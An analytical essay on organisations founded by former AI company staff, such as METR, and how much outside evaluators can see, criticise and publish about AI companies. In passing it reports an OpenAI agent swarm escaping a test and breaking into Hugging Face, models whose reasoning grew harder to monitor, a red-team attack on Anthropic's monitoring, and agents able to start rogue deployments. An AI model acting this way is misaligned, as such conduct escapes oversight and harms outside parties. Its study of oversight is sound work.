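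These examples probably make rival bodies look more effective than they are. These groups are well known because their founders were famous, they lasted, or a dispute over their advice went on for years. A few scientists who wrote a letter, got a polite reply and gave up would leave almost no trace. Even the Red Team is well documented mainly because the health ministry released its papers and a parliamentary inquiry put Baidjoe under oath. There must be some hidden successes too, where an official used an outsider's report and never mentioned it. But a group has every reason to advertise a success, and groups that fail have usually stopped writing.

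## How far does the comparison hold?

The record of rival advisory bodies tells us something about founder organisations only if the two are alike in the ways that affected the outcome. The argument from analogy runs as follows:

1. Founder organisations share certain features with rival advisory bodies. Their members are experts, they advise from outside the official system, and they claim to serve the public against people in power.
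2. Those features explain how the rival bodies fared.
3. Founder organisations should therefore fare much the same, with little effect on whoever rejects their advice and occasional success with somebody else.

The first premise is true of the AI Futures Project and AVERI, and roughly true of METR, although METR also works for official bodies. But it does little to distinguish these organisations, because it also fits many think tanks in Washington.

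The second premise is weaker. All the earlier bodies had experts working from outside, so this can't explain why they fared differently. It seems to have mattered more whether the advice reached an authority that was free to use it. That depends mostly on the audience, so the founders' backgrounds matter less than whether AI companies and governments resemble the audiences that listened. Four differences affect the answer.

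### A company instead of a government

Organisations founded by former staff probably have less influence over AI companies than the earlier bodies had over governments, partly because voters can replace a government. For the fine-particle panel and the Climate Council, policy moved towards their advice only after a change of government. Chatbot users can't vote out a company's management, and shareholders have little reason to do so over a safety finding that doesn't threaten profits. British ministers have also been expected, since the Nutt affair, to explain why they ignore advice, but companies owe outsiders no such explanation.

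Organisations founded by former AI company staff should have a stronger position with governments than the earlier rival bodies did. A minister who accepted Nutt's advice had to concede that the government's own drug policy was wrong, whereas accepting that an AI company's safety claims are wrong concedes much less, and the minister can often act on it. Most of the earlier rivals had no comparable authority to appeal to. The advantage shrinks if a government has publicly sided with the companies, because criticism of them then reflects on the government too.

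### No recognised role to inherit

The Climate Council took over an official body's audience, and the fine-particle panel took over an official procedure. Organisations founded by former AI company staff mostly had no official audience or procedure to take over. METR, for example, works alongside Britain's AI Security Institute and did not replace it.

In its early years METR ran informal tests with OpenAI and Anthropic. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it argued that outside evaluators needed formal arrangements and guaranteed access, and acknowledged that it had neither. The role of outside evaluators was still undefined in September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee)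 should see or how they should report.

This makes the AI organisations weaker, at least for now. EPA staff knew what kind of document the fine-particle panel had sent and which rule its number belonged in, but there is no equivalent next step if METR finds a company's safety argument inadequate. The companies also choose their own reviewers, which experts called a concern in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report that draws on Reuters.

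One advantage of having no official body in this role is that founder organisations can help to define it. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and that reports should disclose redactions and limits on access. Independent SAGE had no such opportunity because the official committee already filled the role.

### Resignation instead of dismissal

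A sacking brings useful publicity, as Nutt and the Climate Council found. Of the AI founders in this comparison, only Gebru says her employer fired her. Barnes's move from OpenAI caused no comparable public row, so she would have found it hard to raise much money from public anger.

People who resign are harder to write off as bitter than people who were dismissed, and they can more easily go on working with their old employers. As an evaluator, METR needs continued access to AI companies, so it should be in a stronger position than a body of dismissed advisers. The benefit is smaller for the AI Futures Project, which depends more on public attention.

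METR's good relations with AI companies have raised the suspicion that it is too close to them, whereas nobody accused Nutt of being too close to the home secretary. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the critics who doubt METR's independence from Anthropic include David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI.

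### Evidence that belongs to the companies

The most important difference is access to evidence. The earlier bodies could mostly work from public evidence. Outsiders can likewise test an AI model once a company has released it, but they normally can't examine unreleased models, training records or how a company's own staff use its systems. Some of the most serious risks may arise there.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. This is reasonable, but it leaves the company to decide who can check its claims. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions.

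An organisation without access to the company is therefore weaker than the earlier bodies. If the company grants access, the organisation may know far more about it than Independent SAGE knew about the UK government, but the company can withdraw that access.

So far, access doesn't seem to have stopped METR from criticising AI companies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed, and partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. These criticisms are fairly ordinary, and a competent outsider with the same document might have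 made some of them. But they show that a reviewer who depends on a company's cooperation can still publicly criticise its work.

### The atomic scientists of 1945

The scientists who built the atomic bomb are a closer precedent than Nutt or the epidemiologists. Like former AI company staff, they had worked on a secret project, the Manhattan Project, and the Army's security rules still bound them when they began to campaign.

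Manhattan Project scientists had already tried confidential advice. In July 1945 some of them petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing detailed surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The United States bombed Hiroshima in August anyway.

Their next dispute was about who would control atomic energy in peacetime. On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which originated in the War Department. It would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic materials, research and information, and punished people who disclosed secrets with fines and prison. A military officer could have held the commission's most powerful post. Andrew May, who chaired the House committee responsible, at first allowed only one day of hearings.

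The best-connected insiders mostly supported or accepted the bill. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for it, as did the wartime research chiefs Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable. The opposition came largely from scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories. Similarly, when a senior figure at an AI company tells a legislator that experts are content, experts with less influence may disagree.

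The opponents went to Washington, lobbied Congress and talked to the press. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some discussed breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. They won a second day of hearings on 18 October, at which the physicists Leo Szilard and Herbert Anderson testified. Unions, women's clubs and the Farm Bureau supported them, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

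In November the laboratory groups formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. Veterans of the project also founded the movement's own publication, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, before the end of the year.

Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, according to APS, the American physicists' society. Meanwhile, Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, had persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee with himself as chair and the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. Its members spent weeks learning about physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced a rival bill, and on 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a commission of five civilians in charge.

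#### How much credit they deserve

Historians are generous to the scientists. Stephanie Hinnershitz, who wrote the museum's account, concludes that they succeeded in their broader mission. She quotes a legal scholar who wrote in 1948 that they had become "a major political factor" in the legislation. The Federation of American Scientists claims in *Our History* that it was "instrumental" in passing the act.

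However, several legislators also opposed the May-Johnson bill, and one of Truman's own aides gave him a list of its faults, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex at Oak Ridge. The Federation was also only weeks old when Truman changed his mind, so much of the credit belongs to the looser local groups. Still, without the scientists' protests, May would probably have had his single day of hearings and a much quicker vote. This is better evidence of influence than any of the more recent bodies can offer.

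#### What they failed to obtain

The act fell well short of what the scientists wanted. Congress added a Military Liaison Committee and let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The amendments gave the military "ample influence" over weapons development, according to an EBSCO reference article. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist just back from lobbying in Washington, called the revised bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

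They also had a setback on secrecy. McMahon's first version provided for sharing scientific and technical information, but Congress tightened it after a spy case became public in February 1946. The final act kept data on atomic weapons and fissionable material secret until the commission chose to release them. The museum's article describes the restrictions on scientific knowledge as relaxed, which seems too favourable.

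They failed to achieve their largest aim, international control of atomic energy. No campaign in Washington could have secured Soviet agreement. Even the civilian commission disappointed some of its supporters. In *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, Hewlett and Duncan describe a furious 1948 letter from Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill. He thought the commission was reluctant to do anything that conservatives in Congress or the armed forces might dislike.

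#### Where the precedent differs

The atomic scientists could argue in public because their case did not depend on secrets. Everybody knew the bomb worked, and the dispute was about who should control it. Organisations founded by former AI company staff often have to show how capable or dangerous a system is before anyone will discuss controlling it, and the best evidence may be confidential.

The atomic scientists also had a bill to stop, and Congress was going to make a decision on a subject its members knew they didn't understand. There were also many more scientists than there are staff at founder organisations. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Protest Movements* says the Federation had about 3,000 members at its height, and another entry, *Federation of American Scientists*, estimates that about 90% of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported its mission. A founder organisation with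 seven staff can't claim to represent the profession in this way. If the precedent is a good guide, open support from people who still work at the AI companies would help founder organisations more than another famous resignation.

### Bank examiners

Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking. In the September 2026 essay that proposed embedded evaluators, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the regulatory supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank employees. Anthropic repeated the comparison in October, when six METR employees began working inside the company. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners there to catch dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. Clubic reports that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

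The comparison with bank examiners describes the information problem well, but examiners also have legal powers. In the United States, they work for agencies such as the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The law requires regular examinations, and examiners can inspect a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

An examiner who finds a serious problem can issue a "matter requiring attention", which starts a formal correction process. A milder "supervisory observation" lets the bank choose its own remedy but can become a formal matter if the bank fails to act, as Moore & Van Allen's *Five Takeaways From The Clearing House Annual Conference* (2026) explains. If the bank still resists, the agency can order it to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. Examiners also have definite standards for deciding whether a weakness justifies a formal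 matter. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), these are the agency's standards for legal violations and for the bank's safety and soundness.

METR has none of these powers. It can't compel Anthropic to produce a document or order it to stop training a model. Gyges argues that METR is no meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. This slightly overstates the case, since expelling METR after a critical report would be embarrassing, and politicians and customers would notice. But Anthropic could choose to accept that embarrassment, and a bank has no such choice when it receives a legal order.

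Examiners must by law keep most of their findings confidential, while METR can publish its own, subject to the redactions that its agreement with Anthropic allows. METR has to rely on publicity where an examiner can rely on enforcement, so how much it may publish matters more.

Staffing is another weak point. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners and decades of established process at large banks. His firm sells security services, so he has an interest in more testing, but he is surely right that six people will have to leave a lot unread.

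Legal powers don't guarantee results either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. Governments can also weaken the examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. AI evaluators with a legal mandate would be stronger than METR is now, but, like the EPA's limit on fine particles, they would be vulnerable to the next change of government.

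### Four expectations

These comparisons lead to four expectations that evidence could confirm or refute.

Founders' knowledge from their old jobs should lose most of its value within a few years, because models and company practices change quickly. Current access to the companies should matter much more. If this is right, organisations with access will report problems that nobody outside could have found, while those without it will produce work that any capable outsider could have done. If former employees kept making specific and accurate claims about a company long after they left, without fresh information, that would be evidence against this view.

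Money should matter more to these organisations than it did to the earlier advisory bodies. The fine-particle panel could work unpaid because its evidence was public and its task was short. Testing AI models takes computing power and engineers whom the AI companies would also hire, so poorer organisations will probably stick to forecasting and policy. There is less reason to expect a bigger budget to get an organisation's advice taken. This view would be wrong about testing if volunteers matched METR's evaluations, and wrong about influence if better-funded organisations clearly had their advice taken more often.

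These organisations will probably earn credibility through a public record of accurate work and a willingness to criticise the companies that give them access. A founder's former job may win a first hearing but probably not much more. If so, we should see even people who dislike the AI safety movement using these organisations' measurements. If trust simply depends on what people already think of the companies, as trust in Independent SAGE seems to have depended on what people thought of the government, accuracy matters less than predicted here. It would be a bad sign if METR's reviews became gentler as its access grew.

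Companies will probably accept narrow repairs that fit their existing procedures, such as closing a hole in a monitoring system, and resist advice that would require them to give up an important release. Governments will probably act mainly when they already have a decision to make, as Congress did in 1945, and can use the advice more or less as written. This forecast is too pessimistic if a company holds back a major model chiefly because a founder organisation objected, and too optimistic if companies leave even small, well-documented faults unrepaired.

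## What do former employees know, and what may they say?

People who leave an AI company know confidential facts, such as model designs, unpublished test results and release plans. They also understand how the company works, including who can stop a release, which arguments tend to succeed and what happens to people who object, though this knowledge is harder to list. They may also still be in contact with former colleagues.

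Former employees face the tightest limits on sharing confidential facts about the company. Trade secret law and the confidentiality agreements they signed when they joined still apply after they leave, but neither normally stops them from using their general experience or giving opinions. A non-disparagement agreement, however, forbids them to criticise the company, even when the criticism rests entirely on public information. They may stay in touch with friends who still work there, but those friends have to follow the company's rules about what they tell outsiders.

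The facts also go out of date fastest. A release plan is useless after the release, and a test result matters mainly until the next model arrives. Model designs can stay valuable for longer, and companies guard them closely. When Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access in October 2026, it told its employees to share information with them, except about model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

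A former employee's understanding of the company probably stays accurate for years if the same people remain in charge and face the same competition. Contacts inside the company dwindle as friends change jobs, but those who remain can explain what has changed since the employee left, so a company worried about leaks has good reason to watch these contacts.

### Two departures in 2024

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and Brundage in October. Changes since then have made much of their knowledge of the company out of date.

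| Change at OpenAI | Date | Time since Kokotajlo left | Time since Brundage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers | May 2024 | 1 month | Still employed |
| Released its first reasoning model | September 2024 | 5 months | Still employed |
| Rewrote its frontier safety policy, the rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards | April 2025 | 12 months | 6 months |
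| Released GPT-6 Astra and promised outside evaluators employee-like access | September 2026 | 29 months | 23 months |
| Released GPT-6.2 Astra and signed its first agreements with embedded evaluators | November 2026 | 31 months | 25 months |

The reasoning model matters most here, because models of this type work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Kokotajlo may have heard about work on the model before he left, but he never saw how the company handled the finished product. In 2026, OpenAI researchers were trying to find out why the chain of thought had become harder to monitor in the Astra models. Neither Kokotajlo nor Brundage can have learned about that problem from his old job.

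Sam Altman still runs OpenAI, and the company still races its competitors. If either former employee argues that commercial pressure weakens safety promises, his experience is probably almost as relevant as it was in 2024. But he needs public evidence or a newer source for claims about what the newest model can do.

Brundage left OpenAI for more freedom and independence, not to reveal secrets. In his farewell letter he wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He accepted that a company needs some limits, and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too restrictive for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought the public was right to be wary of policy ideas from industry. AVERI's work on audit standards depends more on his freedom to write than on any confidential information from 2024.

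### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, a person who left OpenAI could have to choose between the freedom to criticise the company and a great deal of money. OpenAI paid much of its staff's compensation in equity, which vested over several years, and employees tended to assume that vested equity was theirs to keep. But a letter in the exit papers, which Hasnain Lakhani quotes from documents that Vox obtained, told leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The release banned them from criticising the company.

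Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, saw the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, she wrote that it barred them for life from criticising the company and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. The agreement's wording supports her account. It gave departing employees no right to equity that it did not expressly cover, and they kept the equity it did cover only while the agreement stayed in effect. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* relays a further Vox report that OpenAI told one man who refused to sign that it could stop him from selling his equity.

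It's doubtful whether a court would have enforced all this. Employees had agreed in advance to sign a general release of legal claims when they left, and such a release doesn't normally include a lifelong ban on criticism. Business Insider reports that a California employment lawyer called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". But an employee would have had to risk a fortune in vested equity to test the terms in court.

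Kokotajlo refused to sign. He later wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He estimated that the equity would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied, so refusing protected his right to give opinions but didn't allow him to disclose secrets. His willingness to give up the equity is strong evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show whether his forecasts are any good.

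OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's first article. Altman said the company had never taken back anybody's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then, according to NBC Los Angeles. The company released most former staff from the ban, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed. The exceptions were agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, according to Quartz. If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity.

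Altman's claim of ignorance is hard to judge. Vox published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and that staff had noticed it about a month before the story broke. A busy chief executive may sign papers without reading them properly, but this provision could cost his employees most of their savings.

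While the agreement was in force, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no concerns or because they had signed it.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

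The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it covers illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They made four requests:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics through their equity.
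2. They should let current and former staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should support open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first request. The Decoder reported that it also had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee. The company ran the hotline, so it met only part of the second request, and Altman was then on the committee. A month later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to a related complaint, writing that the company had never tied vested equity to such agreements. He said it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance deals, was now removing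 them, and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns.

The last request is much more demanding. A company would have to forgive somebody for publishing information it had a legal right to protect, and accept that its own channels had failed. It's hard to imagine a company agreeing to this unless a law forced it to.

In 2026, people at the companies spoke much more openly. That summer, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety staff, quit in September and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic the same month, publicly warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives.

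### Joe Benton's move to METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 and announced two weeks later that he would join METR. His knowledge of an AI company was therefore about 28 months more recent than Kokotajlo's. An organisation can keep its knowledge current by regularly hiring people who have just left AI companies, though what each new hire knows starts to go out of date immediately.

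Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He thinks the political will to restrain AI progress is unlikely to emerge while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. A company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He hoped to show at METR that independent checks are possible.

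His post reports that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of what they are building, and feel that less careful people would take their place if they stopped. He also thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's that summer. The post gives away no technical secrets, and an outsider could have guessed some of what it says, but with less reason to be confident.

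If METR asks Benton to assess Anthropic, he will be judging recent colleagues and perhaps his own work. METR will have to weigh his knowledge against that conflict of interest whenever it assigns him to a project.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Some of the best-informed former employees were fired. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information.

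In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine some of its internal records, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several companies to promise not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

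On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside. About a week later OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

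#### The reasons they heard

Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details of what he had said or when. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a copy of an NPR report.

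Korbak doesn't think this was the real reason. He believes OpenAI fired him because he had been warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In their first interview, the two men said OpenAI had punished them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests (Roose and Newton, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, 2026).

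OpenAI gave Wang a different explanation, telling her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the executive had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she later asked. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI has since said that it had no problem with the access itself, but has not said publicly what she did wrong.

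OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement from the company's research leaders, who cited a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

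#### How strong is each side's case?

OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of public criticism from the same people. On 11 September, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). Hundreds of his colleagues had signed the petition. If the company had simply wanted to punish criticism, it could have done so earlier and punished many other people.

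OpenAI says its policies were clear, but Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff were still developing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. OpenAI could answer this by showing which rule each of the three broke, but it hasn't. It may have a good excuse, since an employer can have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss a dismissal, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

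In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the real cause was a memo about poor security that he had shared with the board. Most of the detail comes from Aschenbrenner himself.

It's also possible that the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people with less troublesome contacts. There isn't enough public evidence to settle this.

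The effect on outside evaluators doesn't depend much on who is right. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He isn't neutral, but the fear would be reasonable, because two people whose jobs involved contact with outside researchers lost those jobs, and both say the company cited that contact. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less than they permit.

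The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost from NPR. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Written limits at least leave employees less to guess about, but they also give the company a great deal of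 control over informal contacts.

### Shared assumptions and grudges

There are two opposing reasons to distrust former insiders. After years at an AI company, they may share its assumptions, for instance that superintelligence is close and that technical experts should guide the response. Or they may resent the company and believe the worst of it.

Benton's post gives some support to the worry about shared assumptions. He writes that fear of human extinction is not a fringe view inside the companies, and that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all called the risk a global priority. So when an organisation founded and staffed by former employees repeats this warning, it is not fully independent confirmation. Agreement among ten people who learned to think about AI at the same few companies is weaker evidence than agreement among ten who formed their views separately.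 But working at an AI company doesn't always lead to these views, as Gebru's focus on present harms shows.

Grudges and new loyalties can also bias what former employees say. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a court filing that Fortune (2025) describes, and accused him of lying to employees about his part in the exit agreements. Markov was working for Anthropic by then, so he had reason to think badly of a competitor. Part of his accusation can be checked against the documents Altman signed, which show that he approved the powers over equity, but not that he remembered them or meant to deceive anyone.

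The usual reply is that outsiders who haven't worked at an AI company misread technical evidence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called press reporting on Astra's reasoning "confused", though he shared the underlying worry about models that humans can't monitor. He had an interest in correcting the story, but reporters who have never trained a model can easily mistake a change in how it writes for a change in how it thinks. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues similarly for highly informed critics, who can explain exactly what a company is doing and why it is wrong.

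However, this is an argument for technical skill, which people can also acquire outside AI companies. METR brought in Greenblatt from Redwood to help analyse the Hugging Face logs, and he was useful because he could read them. Organisations that mix former company staff with people who learned the subject elsewhere, as the AI Futures Project already does, should be less exposed to shared assumptions.

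The weight a former insider's account deserves also depends on the type of claim. The account of OpenAI's exit terms held up because the documents existed, and would have done so however bitter the source was. Forecasts are more vulnerable because colleagues who share assumptions can easily make the same mistake. Claims about motive, such as Korbak's explanation of his dismissal, are the hardest to check from outside. He may be right, but without the company's records we have mainly his word against OpenAI's.

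## What do AI companies let outside evaluators see and publish?

Former employees lose access to a company's records when they leave, so an organisation that wants current evidence has to negotiate for it. The agreement sets out what the evaluator may see, who can block or cut its report, and who can end the arrangement. METR has worked under several quite different sets of terms since 2023, and those terms largely determine how far others can check its findings.

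A company with a veto can block a whole report, while a company with a redaction right can remove only non-public information. Redaction can still seriously weaken a report if the best evidence is non-public, as METR's work at Anthropic showed in November 2026.

### The GPT-4 and Claude pilots

METR's team tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that, starting with the launch of GPT-4, it has let independent groups examine its models before release.

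METR's access to GPT-4 was too limited for firm conclusions. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the team still had to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) before it could reliably judge the model's riskiest abilities. The final version might have been more capable than the early one, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. The pilots could therefore have revealed a dangerous ability, but not finding one was weak evidence that GPT-4 had none.

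METR worked under confidentiality agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The companies had not formally agreed to let the results affect a release. They had also made no lasting commitment on access, so they could have stopped cooperating at any time. METR therefore said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. It particularly wanted to correct the belief that it oversaw all the leading companies and would raise the alarm if something was badly wrong.

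Terms improved slowly after that. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. According to METR (2025), Anthropic put much of its evidence in the public version, including test results, observations of models in use and information about safeguards. This was an advance because readers could compare METR's review with the report itself. But METR acknowledged that its practices would not have held up against a developer who tried to game the process. Some other agreements still required METR to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval, which in effect gave the company a veto.

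METR also has its own strict secrecy rules. Its staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, and only the people working on an evaluation can see what the model wrote. As of February 2026, METR told staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. It even warned them against confirming that METR does not have access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to. These rules are sensible for an organisation that several competitors trust with their secrets, but they also mean that METR's silence about a company is not evidence that the company is doing well.

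### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR published the result on 19 May.

The companies gave METR access to their best internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also told METR how they monitored their own use of AI and how quickly their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which also drew on its tests of released models and on the exercise in which a METR employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems.

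METR found that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones.

No company had a right to approve the public report. Participants received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. These terms were clearly better than those in the older agreements. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes with unusual candour what the companies could still do.

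#### Silent exit

Any company could leave the pilot without METR announcing it, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its non-public information. Each company saw its private report before deciding whether to give that approval. A company with an embarrassing report could therefore have withdrawn, and the public report would have described only the companies that stayed.

Readers can see that four companies finished the pilot, but under its terms they would not have been told if a fifth had dropped out. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, a report on the remaining ones will make the industry look safer than it is. This matters less for a pilot that included four of the largest developers than it would for a regular scheme that governments relied on. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

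#### Redactions and unflattering claims

Each company could also remove or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it says was a subjective judgement. The report does not mark the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR states that, apart from the exceptions it marks, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

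METR depends on good relations with the companies and admits that this affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

This admission is milder than it first sounds, because a careful author would drop any claim that was both weak and beside the point. But METR describes the rule only for claims that would embarrass a company. Many small decisions that all favour the companies could make a report noticeably gentler without making any sentence false. The report also lacks comparisons, so it will give little help to a minister who wants to know which of the four companies most needs attention.

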